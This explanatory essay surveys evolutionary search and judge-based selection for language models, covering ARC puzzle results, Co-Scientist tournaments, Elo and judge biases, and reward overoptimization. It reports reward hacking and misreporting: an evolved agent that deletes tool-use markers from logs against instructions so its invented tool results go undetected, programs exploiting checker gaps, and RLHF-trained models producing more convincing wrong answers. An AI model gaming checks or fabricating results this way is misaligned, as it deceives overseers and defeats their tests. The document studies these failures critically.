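Evolution can also act on the model itself. Ordinary training works out which way to adjust each weight. In *Evolutionary System 2 Reasoning*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted weights at random and kept what worked, a method they called Evolutionary Reasoning Optimization. They made 1,000 randomly altered copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and scored each on a visual puzzle. They then averaged the weights of the best copy from each of four separate groups, or islands, and made 1,000 new copies around that average. They repeated this for twelve generations on four graphics processors.

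The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of coloured grids in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Over 15 puzzles, the evolved models averaged 0.862, compared with 0.738 for GPT-5. Ma and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that a weak model had acquired powerful reasoning ability.

One reason is that the score gives partial credit for answers that resemble the correct grid. The evolved models solved three of the 15 puzzles exactly, as did GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning effort setting. The original Qwen model solved none.

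The more serious problem is that the search ran separately for each puzzle, choosing a model from 12,000 tries by checking them against that puzzle's answer. Ma and colleagues describe no test of these models on other puzzles, and they leave evolution across many puzzles for future work. The chosen models may reason better, or they may just happen to draw the right grid. Models trained in the ordinary way have since nearly solved the benchmark. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5%.

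### Scoring loopholes

Zhang and colleagues found a scoring loophole when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to address a different fault. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and reported invented results. The researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this. The agent's program added special markers to the log whenever it used a tool. The checker looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they showed that the model was imitating tool use.

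One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the problem. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes by removing the markers from the log, against explicit instructions. The checker then had nothing to detect, so the model could go on inventing results. This happened even though the agents could not read the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits were more common when agents could read it, so hiding the code helps but doesn't prevent them all.

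Selection can also find a loophole by trial and error, without any agent looking for one. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks in *Evolution or Illusion?*. One task was to schedule database transactions to finish as soon as possible. The official checker tested whether a schedule listed any transaction twice, but not whether it listed them all. The best program that didn't exploit this gap scored about 4,400. One of the methods, AdaEvolve, found a program that scored 21,277 by scheduling only one in every hundred transactions.

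Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found this trick. The researchers would probably have missed it with a single run, but a developer who runs forty searches and keeps the best result is almost sure to select it. The trick also spreads within a run like any other advantage. In the worst case, the 69 best distinct programs all used it.

Some loopholes are harder to catch. In a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, the checker calculated the bill from network data that the program had submitted. Running the program again gave the same false bill, so the researchers had to compare the submitted data with the real network.

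### Evolution against repeated sampling

A developer who can check answers can ask the language model for a new solution thousands of times and keep the best. This method, called *repeated sampling*, is simpler than evolution because it has variation and selection but no inheritance: no attempt builds on an earlier one. Comparing the two methods therefore shows what inheritance adds.

Researchers usually compare evolution with fresh sampling at an equal number of attempts, which favours evolution. A request to improve a program includes that program and often several others, whereas a request for a fresh solution includes only the task. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), the IBM group from the scheduling example, found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that an evolutionary attempt used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and a fresh one 4,000 to 6,000. They had logged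 40 runs of 200 attempts for each method on each task, at an average of 194 million tokens. They then compared the two methods at the same number of tokens, after removing the exploits they had found.

| Task | Best score from evolution divided by best score from sampling |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Data transfer between cloud centres | 0.99 to 1.05 |
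| Packing circles in a square | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Running language models on shared servers | 1.00 |

Evolution won clearly on one task out of five. On the others it led by 5% or less, and in one case it fell slightly behind. Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin is often an artefact of how the budget is counted, but their figures suggest that exploits mattered more. With exploits removed, evolution's average advantage was 9% at equal attempts and 7% at equal tokens, so counting tokens instead of attempts removed only about a fifth of it. Removing the exploit in transaction scheduling cut AdaEvolve's score from five times that of sampling to 1.02 times.

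The comparison may also understate how well evolution works, because it ended when the researchers ran out of fresh samples. By then, results from sampling had mostly levelled off, but those from evolution were still improving. Even a difference of a few per cent can matter in mathematics, where a slightly better packing is a new result.

The pattern across tasks makes sense given how many separate improvements a good solution needs. Suppose it needs five, and the language model has a one-in-ten chance of finding any one of them in a given attempt. A fresh attempt must find all five at once, which takes about 100,000 tries on average. Evolution can keep each improvement while it looks for the next, which takes about 50 tries, so it is far more efficient even if each try uses six times the resources. If the solution needs only one improvement, both methods take about ten tries and evolution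 uses six times the resources overall. Oved and colleagues similarly suggest that editing a good program keeps producing improvements on the Heilbronn problem, whereas writing a fresh program works nearly as well on the other tasks.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared purpose-built evolutionary systems with two simple methods at the same budget. In every setting, at least one of the simple methods did as well or better. One was plain repeated sampling. The other generates a batch of programs, shows some of the successful ones to the model and asks for a new batch, which is a basic form of evolution. The result is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate evolutionary systems than against building new programs from earlier ones. They also found that what the programs were allowed to vary mattered more than how the search was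 run.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to self-improving agents. Yan and colleagues compared their method mainly with another evolutionary method, so we don't know what their starting agent would have achieved with billions of tokens' worth of repeated attempts. Evolved agents do have a practical advantage, because they can work on new tasks without the many attempts and the checker that repeated sampling needs each time.

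### Proof as a fitness score

The scheduling loophole existed because a test covers only what its author thought to check. A *formal proof* can cover every case. Someone states exactly what a program should do, in a language precise enough for a computer, and a proof checker then confirms each step of the argument that the program always does it. Checking a proof is quick even though finding it may be hard, and people who distrust the author can repeat the check themselves.

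CryptOpt, an evolutionary search from shortly before ChatGPT, speeds up cryptographic code, where a small error can be a security hole. It makes simple changes, such as reordering instructions, and keeps the fastest version. A separate program, which its designers have proved correct, then checks that the result computes the same mathematical function as the original. This check means that nobody has to trust the search, and the same would be true if a language model proposed the changes.

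In CryptOpt, speed is the fitness score and the proof is only a filter, because a proof either passes or fails. If no candidate in a population has a complete proof yet, selection has no basis for preferring one over another. Evolution therefore needs a measure of partial progress alongside the proof, and that measure can have loopholes of its own.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that the statement proved is the one somebody meant. Suppose the developers of the scheduling task had required a proof that no schedule lists a transaction twice. The program that ignores 99 out of every 100 transactions would satisfy this in every case, and its proof would be valid. The developers wanted every transaction to appear exactly once, but the checker checks only the requirement they wrote down. Mathematicians face a similar risk when they translate a theorem into formal language. In Lean, a widely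 used language for proofs, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not state what its author intended.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Even when the check is exactly what the developer meant, it applies only to the answer, not to how the candidate reached it. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the shared digit also works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If a teacher selected pupils on these four fractions alone, those who use this trick would do as well as those who understand division. The trick fails on other fractions, such as 13/39, where it gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

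Held-out tests can expose such tricks, and the results for evolved agents are mixed. Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model in the agent evolved on SWE-bench with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same new model. After the same change, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8%, only slightly above the original agent's 35.6%. The gains were also uneven when they tested each agent on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent, while the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original.

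The gains that did transfer came from better tools and working methods. Zhang and colleagues kept the language models inside their agents fixed, as did Yan and colleagues, so evolution couldn't have changed how the models themselves reason. For example, an agent that makes five attempts and submits the best one will solve more tasks, even if the reasoning in each attempt is no better than before.

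## How are competing arguments ranked when no answer key exists?

Suppose six chemists each propose a reason why a new battery fades after a month, and the laboratory can test only one. No program can check the explanations the way a test suite checks code, so somebody has to read them and decide which one is most worth testing.

A judge could score each explanation out of ten, but a 7 may not mean the same thing each time. Many systems therefore use *pairwise judging*, in which the judge reads two candidates and names the better one. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose it in *EvoScientist* because it can produce a stable ranking from noisy verdicts without requiring consistent scores. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six candidates to 210 for 21, though a rating system can estimate the ranking from only some of them.

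### How an Elo rating works

The usual choice is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. All candidates start with the same number of points. Before A meets B, their ratings *R* give A's expected chance of winning:

*E*(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

After the contest, A's rating changes by

*K* · (*S* − *E*(A))

where *S* is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and *K* is a step size that the developer chooses. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

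If A has 1500 points and B has 1300, the formula gives A a 76% chance of winning. With a step size of 32, A gains 7.7 points for a win and loses 24.3 for a defeat. If A does win 76% of the time, its gains and losses cancel out, so its rating stays about the same. If A wins more often, its rating rises until the predicted win rate matches the actual one.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a candidate's strength. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C nine times for every loss. Judges need not behave like this. Suppose a judge compares ideas on novelty, feasibility and clarity, and picks whichever wins on two of the three. Three ideas might rank as follows:

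| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Feasibility | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Three competitors can form a cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If all three start with a rating of 1500 and each pair meets once, in that order, they finish within three points of one another. The ratings then imply about even odds for every pair, although every result is certain. If A meets B more often than it meets C, A ranks first, but only because of the schedule. In an evolving population, copies of B would give A easy wins, so A would spread. That would help C spread, which would then help B, and the population could keep cycling without improving.

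The rating also measures only what the judge prefers. More contests average out a judge's random mistakes, but they don't remove a consistent bias. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good arguments 60% of the time, the longer one ends up rated about 70 points higher, because 400 · log₁₀(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 70.

### Google's Co-Scientist

The best-documented system that breeds arguments this way is Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, first described it, and *Nature* published a revised account in May 2026. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. Several agents then work on it in parallel, each of them a Gemini 2.0 language model with its own instructions:

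- The Supervisor agent assigns tasks and computing time to the others.
- The Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
- The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
- The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and finds duplicates.
- The Ranking agent runs the tournament. It compares two hypotheses by simulating a scientific debate about them, then picks a winner, and the Elo ratings change accordingly.
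- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones.
- The Meta-review agent looks for recurring faults in the reviews and debates, and passes its summary to the other agents.

The Evolution agent can create a new hypothesis by combining the best parts of several, simplifying one, making one more practical to test, or deliberately moving away from the current favourites. It never replaces the hypotheses it draws on, and each new one is rated separately through the tournament.

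The Meta-review agent lets the system learn during a run without changing the model's weights. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a drug for a disease of the nervous system. If 90% of the reviews mention that the drug may not pass from the blood into the brain, the Meta-review agent uses its summary of them to tell the Reflection agent to check this every time. The Generation agent also receives the summary but uses it selectively, to avoid fitting its hypotheses too closely to the reviewers' complaints. Otherwise, it could learn to avoid the usual complaints without fixing the underlying fault.

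Scientists can add their own hypotheses and reviews at any point. In a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal, and the final review of the candidates took about three hours.

### Evidence from the system's own ratings

Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses earned higher ratings as it spent more computing time on them. On 15 expert-written goals, it also earned higher ratings than other leading models. Experts then entered their own best guesses for these goals, and Co-Scientist revised them. The revised guesses eventually earned higher ratings than the hypotheses it had produced alone. Gottweis and colleagues note that Co-Scientist assigned these ratings itself, with no independent ground truth.

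A rising top rating is also weak evidence because luck alone can produce it. If a judge picks winners by coin toss among 100 equally good hypotheses, their ratings will diverge even if they all start the same. With a step size of 32, the ratings spread out until their standard deviation is about 50 points, and the highest is then about 130 points above the average. The comparison with other models is more informative because different systems get the same goals, but it still depends on the judge.

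### A check against known answers

The paper's supplement contains a better test of the ratings. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each as a research goal. The tournament ran without the answer key. Afterwards, the researchers sorted the responses into 50-point rating bands and counted the correct ones in each.

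Higher-rated responses were correct more often. Easy questions could have produced this pattern if their responses filled the top rating bands, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times to measure the difficulty of each band. When they separately compared responses to the same question, the higher-ranked ones were again more accurate on average. The top-rated response to each question was correct 78.4% of the time.

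The ratings therefore partly reflect which answers are correct, at least for multiple-choice questions like these. A new hypothesis is harder to judge than a multiple-choice answer, because nobody has narrowed the possibilities to four.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. For some of these tests, they used a second benchmark they had built from 200 recent biology papers, in which the system had to rediscover a paper's hypothesis without seeing it. Several results use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct idea gets a better review score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

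| Part tested | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Novelty score for ideas already published (should be low) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Web search | AUC of reviews, GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Meta-review | AUC of reviews, GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Meta-review | AUC of reviews, recent papers | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Evolution | Correct answers, GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Evolution | Quality score out of 10, recent papers | 4.7 | 5.6 |

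Web search made the clearest difference. Without it, the Reflection agent rated published ideas as new. Even with every aid, the reviews separated right from wrong only moderately well. On the recent papers, they did little better than chance without the Meta-review agent's help.

Gottweis and colleagues call the Evolution agent's revisions crucial, which seems too strong. A revised hypothesis finished top of the ranking on 134 of 150 GPQA questions. On those 134, which the researchers chose for that reason, the number of correct answers rose from 95 to 101 after revision. That gain of 4.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11, so it might be zero. The ratings favoured revision far more strongly than this gain would justify, though some revised hypotheses may have explained the same answer better, and they may also have outnumbered the originals.

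### Expert opinion

Experts reviewed outputs for 11 of the 15 goals without knowing which system had written them. They ranked Co-Scientist against two other Gemini models and OpenAI's o1, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. It also scored highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

The lead is small. If the experts had ranked the four systems at random, each system's average rank over the 11 goals would typically have differed from 2.5 by about a third of a point. Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

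In a larger review, two groups of cancer specialists assessed 78 proposals for using existing drugs against cancer. Their ratings were mostly favourable, and the two groups agreed well (rank correlation of 0.745). But another specialist had already removed the implausible proposals, and all the reviewers worked at one institution.

### Laboratory tests

Laboratory tests are the strongest evidence about Co-Scientist's hypotheses, because how well a hypothesis is written can't affect the result. In the first round, Co-Scientist ranked existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists read the top 30 proposals and chose five drugs to test, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. Co-Scientist had proposed these drugs based on existing evidence, and one of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit as a single treatment in a clinical trial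 with heavily treated patients.

In the second round, the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia. Experts again chose which drugs to test, and one of the three, KIRA6, was active. In the most sensitive leukaemia line, 10 nanomolar halved cell viability. The same effect took 180 nanomolar in a control line without leukaemia, and Gottweis and colleagues present this 18-fold gap as promising.

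But the hypothesis had predicted that KIRA6 would be especially effective against leukaemia cells with a mutation called FLT3-ITD, with one such line, MOLM-13, as the named target. MOLM-13 was the least sensitive line in the test, needing 1,750 nanomolar of the drug, almost ten times as much as the control cells. The drug was active, but the main prediction of the argument for it was wrong. A selection rule that rewarded only active drugs would still have kept the argument, just as the teacher in the fractions example would have kept the pupil who crossed out the sixes.

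Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. The drugs in five of them worked better together in MOLM-13 leukaemia cells than their separate effects would predict, and the same was true of three combinations in a second leukaemia cell line. For liver scarring, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

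These tests provide little evidence about the ranking itself, because they covered only candidates that experts had picked from the top of the list. They don't show how low-ranked candidates, or drugs the experts had chosen unaided, would have done.

One case comes closer to testing the ranking. Researchers had discovered, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA carrying resistance genes spread between species of bacteria because they can use the tails of many different viruses to enter new hosts. The researchers gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background, and after two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. The judge had no access to the known answer, but this is only one question.

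### EvoScientist and EvoSci

Lyu and colleagues' EvoScientist applies a similar tournament to AI research. It writes up to 21 ideas for a question and ranks them by Elo rating for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. The winner becomes a full proposal, and another agent writes and runs the code to test it. The system then records promising and failed directions in a memory that it consults for later questions. Experimental failures can therefore influence which ideas it proposes next, whereas Co-Scientist's tournament uses only verdicts unless a scientist intervenes.

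Lyu and colleagues compared EvoScientist's ideas with those of rival systems on 30 research questions. Google's Gemini-3-flash judged the pairs, and three annotators with PhD-level training judged some of the same pairs. The figures below are EvoScientist's share of wins minus its share of losses, averaged over the four qualities.

| Rival system | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| InternAgent | +83.3 | +84.2 |
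| AI Scientist-v2 | +29.2 | +34.2 |
| Novix | +46.0 | +49.2 |
| K-Dense | +54.5 | +50.8 |

The model and human judges agree closely overall, but they differ on some comparisons. The model judge rated EvoScientist clearer than K-Dense 77% of the time, while the humans did so 53% of the time.

Both kinds of judge also found EvoScientist's ideas more feasible than its rivals'. But when EvoScientist tried to implement its proposed methods, the code ran successfully in only 21.6% of trials, even after the system had learned from earlier attempts.

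*EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) evolves clusters of scientific concepts rather than finished arguments. The program uses the clusters to prompt new research problems. It swaps concepts between clusters, adds rare ones, and keeps the clusters whose ideas received good reviews.

To compare EvoSci with other systems, Xiong and colleagues pool the ideas and pair them for five rounds. For each pair, a model judge is told that a leading conference accepted one idea and rejected the other, and must say which is which. They describe the result as Elo-based, but every win earns one point, however strong the opponent. The judge is also predicting what reviewers would accept, not whether an idea would work. EvoSci came first, but the paper gives it 54 top-ten places in the abstract and 47 in the introduction, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

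### Biases of model judges

Since all these rankings depend on a language model's verdicts, any consistent bias in the model becomes part of the fitness score. By 2023, researchers had found that the order of the answers could sway models used as judges, and that these models tended to favour longer answers and, in some tests, seemed to favour their own.

*Order* bias is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can show the judge the same pair in both orders. Gottweis and colleagues did this with 2,000 pairs. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash only which idea was better, it chose the second one more often. Asking it to simulate a scientific debate first almost eliminated this bias. The debate instruction also made verdicts more accurate when both ideas had high ratings, which is where accuracy matters most in a tournament.

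Researchers usually correct for position bias by judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results. If a judge picks the second of two equally good ideas 60% of the time, each idea wins 60% of the time when shown second and 40% when shown first, which averages to 50%. Lyu and colleagues swap the order this way when they compare systems. Swapping doubles the number of judgments and doesn't correct biases that are unrelated to order.

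One such bias is a judge's preference for its own output. Co-Scientist is exposed to it because Gemini models write, revise, review and rank the hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues checked for it by having four other models, two Gemini and two from OpenAI, rank the outputs for the 15 goals. All four put Co-Scientist first. In EvoScientist, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the ideas and another Gemini model judged them, but the agreement with human judges suggests that this bias did not produce the overall result.

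The standard remedy is to use a panel of models from several companies as judges, but this only partly helps because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share errors. Agreement among four such judges may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent ones.

Length and style are harder to separate from quality, because a better argument often needs more words, and revision tends to add words. The KIRA6 hypothesis ends with a paragraph about its own merits, including the statement that its new details "all address the feedback from the previous version". That statement contains no evidence about the drug, but a judge comparing hypotheses may still give the hypothesis credit for it.

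One correction is to include length in the rating formula, where *L* is the number of words and *b* is the bonus per word:

*E*(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A) + *b* · (*L*(B) − *L*(A))) / 400))

A program estimates *b* and the ratings together from many verdicts, then ranks the candidates by *R* alone. If an extra hundred words adds 70 points, *b* is 0.7, and the ranking excludes those points. Developers can add similar terms for headings, lists or citations. The formula can overcorrect, because if longer arguments won by containing more evidence, it removes that advantage too.

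Another approach is to put all candidates into the same format before judging them, as Gottweis and colleagues did when they turned the 78 cancer proposals into standard grant applications. This removes differences in layout and some differences in length, but confident wording can remain, and the program that rewrites the text may add more.

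## Why does selection by a judge favour persuasion over truth?

Correcting for length or layout removes one of a judge's biases at a time, and selection then acts on the biases that remain. How much harm they do depends on how validity and persuasiveness are correlated among the candidates. Similarly, breeding cows only for milk yield will lower the herd's fertility if the cows that give the most milk tend to be less fertile.

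### The arithmetic of selection

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives it as

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a candidate's value for the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance is positive if candidates with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term accounts for copies that differ from their parents.

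Suppose again that a judge approves 60% of sound arguments and 66% of slick ones, and that each approved argument leaves one exact copy. Let *z* be 1 for a sound argument and 0 for a slick one. If the two kinds are equally common, the covariance between *z* and the number of copies is −0.015, and the average number of copies is 0.63. The share of sound arguments therefore falls by 0.015 / 0.63, or 2.4 percentage points, in one round.

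The equation works for any trait, including one nobody is selecting for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it to track traits that change in language models even though training did not target them.

Breeders use a simpler formula, which *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) relates to Price's:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is how far the selected parents' average exceeds the population average. *R* is how much of this advantage appears in the offspring, and *h*², the heritability, is the fraction that parents pass on.

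Now let a judge's score for an argument be its validity *V* plus its persuasiveness *P*, where *P* stands for everything apart from validity that helps to win the verdict. Both follow a bell curve. Their spreads (standard deviations) are 1 for validity and 2 for persuasiveness, so the arguments differ more in how persuasive they are than in how valid they are. The developer keeps the top 10%. On a bell curve, the average of the top tenth lies 1.755 standard deviations above the overall average, a figure known as the *selection intensity*, *i*. The selected arguments then exceed the population's average validity by

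*S*(V) = *i* · (σ_V² + ρσ_Vσ_P) / √(σ_V² + σ_P² + 2ρσ_Vσ_P)

where σ_V and σ_P are the spreads and ρ is the correlation between validity and persuasiveness. The top of the fraction is the covariance of validity with the score, and the bottom is the spread of the score. For persuasiveness, the top becomes σ_P² + ρσ_Vσ_P.

If the two traits are independent, validity rises by 1.755 × 1/√5 = 0.78 and persuasiveness by 1.755 × 4/√5 = 3.14, so four-fifths of the improvement in the score comes from persuasiveness. These figures change if the traits are correlated.

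| Correlation | Change in validity | Change in persuasiveness | Judge accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +1.42 | +3.35 | 80% |
| 0 | +0.78 | +3.14 | 65% |
| −0.5 | 0 | +3.04 | 50% |
| −0.6 | −0.22 | +3.05 | 46% |

Validity falls when the top of the fraction is negative, which happens when

ρ < −σ_V / σ_P

With these spreads, the threshold is −0.5. If the arguments differed five times as much in persuasiveness as in validity, a correlation below −0.2 would be enough.

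The last column of the table shows how often the judge prefers the more valid of two random arguments. The judge adds up the same two quantities in every row, yet its accuracy ranges from 80% to 46%. A developer who measures the judge's accuracy on today's arguments therefore can't assume the judge will be as accurate on arguments that evolve from them.

Some judges also give validity less weight. If the score is *aV* + *P*, validity falls when the correlation between *V* and *P* is below −*a*σ_V / σ_P. If a judge cannot detect validity, *a* is zero, so any negative correlation makes validity fall.

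Selection itself lowers the correlation between validity and persuasiveness. An argument can reach the top 10% through either, so winners that are weak in one tend to be strong in the other. If the two are uncorrelated in the whole population, their correlation among the winners is about −0.63. This drop alone does not reverse the gains, because the winners also vary less in persuasiveness, which moves the threshold for a reversal to −0.79.

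All these changes are in the selected parents, and offspring keep them only to the extent that they resemble those parents. If offspring inherit half of each advantage, the independent case yields gains of 0.39 in validity and 1.57 in persuasiveness. The two fractions may well differ, because a new argument can easily copy a confident tone while breaking a careful calculation. With heritabilities of 0.3 for validity and 0.8 for persuasiveness, the gains would be 0.24 and 2.51. When parents pass on linked traits together, breeders need a matrix version of the formula, and *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) points out that both versions assume bell-curve distributions.

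The last term in Price's equation can also help the developer. A language model that corrects mistakes while rewriting an argument makes the child more valid than its parent. In the bottom row of the table, rewrites that added 0.3 to validity on average would outweigh the loss from selection.

### Why harder selection widens the gap

Keeping one argument in a thousand, instead of one in ten, raises the selection intensity from 1.755 to 3.367. With a correlation of −0.6, validity then falls by 0.42 instead of 0.22. With no correlation, validity rises by 1.51 and the judge's score by 7.53, so a developer who watched only the score would see five times the real improvement.

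In this simple model, harder selection magnifies a gain or a loss but never turns one into the other. Real systems can behave worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Developers use them as cheap substitutes for human judges. Because human verdicts are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights) in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from most of those labels.

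The researchers then had a language model write *n* responses to a prompt and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, a method called *best-of-n*. The true score first rose and then fell, following the formula

true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The distance *d* measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the language model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which for best-of-*n* equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. That gives 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000.

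They also worked out what random error in the proxy would do. If the error is independent of the true score and both follow bell curves, the real share of any gain in the proxy's score is

Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error))

With the spreads used above, this is one-fifth. Such errors slow the true score's rise but can't make it fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. An evolving population is likely to produce such unfamiliar responses, since each generation starts from the previous one's extremes.

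Larger proxies and more data made the fall smaller. Later researchers found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for training that uses people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In that setting, correcting for length did not eliminate the pattern and may have made it worse.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still finds that the true score rises and then falls as *n* grows in ordinary best-of-*n*, and proposes a more pessimistic selection rule whose results kept improving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. That seems too strong, because *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for the true score: it may rise throughout,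 rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The breeders' arithmetic already produces the first and the last.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of human judgment can support. They modelled the task as picking the best of many draws from a bell curve using limited comparisons, and proved that the true gain cannot exceed

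σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the allowed KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality, and *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, further selection cannot raise this limit, and in practice it may do harm. A curve of this shape closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model.

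Extra data raises the limit slowly because of the logarithm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by about 41%. In a bred population, selection accumulates with every generation, but the judge doesn't improve unless someone supplies new verdicts.

### Training on human approval

In both experiments, one model played the people whom another model was trying to predict, so the results leave out the mistakes that people make. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied those mistakes directly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model's weights so that its responses score higher with a reward model. The score determines which behaviour becomes more common, although no models are bred.

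Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, one built from human verdicts on such arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, because their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

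Then 35 people with reading experience judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues compared the verdicts with ground truth before and after training.

| | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
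| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs themselves were hardly more correct than before. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which tasks it failed can't explain the increase.

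The evaluators' comments suggest how wrong outputs became harder to spot. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs also became harder to read, so the evaluators relied on their own simple tests. One wrong program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

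When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these findings. They reviewed the original paper's code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and especially prone to exploiting scoring loopholes. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

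Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary training. But the alleged bugs concern how the models learned, so if the human verdicts are sound, they still show that training on a faulty score can produce errors that people find harder to detect. A developer who evolves arguments using a judge's verdicts is probably using a faulty score.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

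*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the clearest experiment on selection for persuasion. In three studies, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. The researchers also used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

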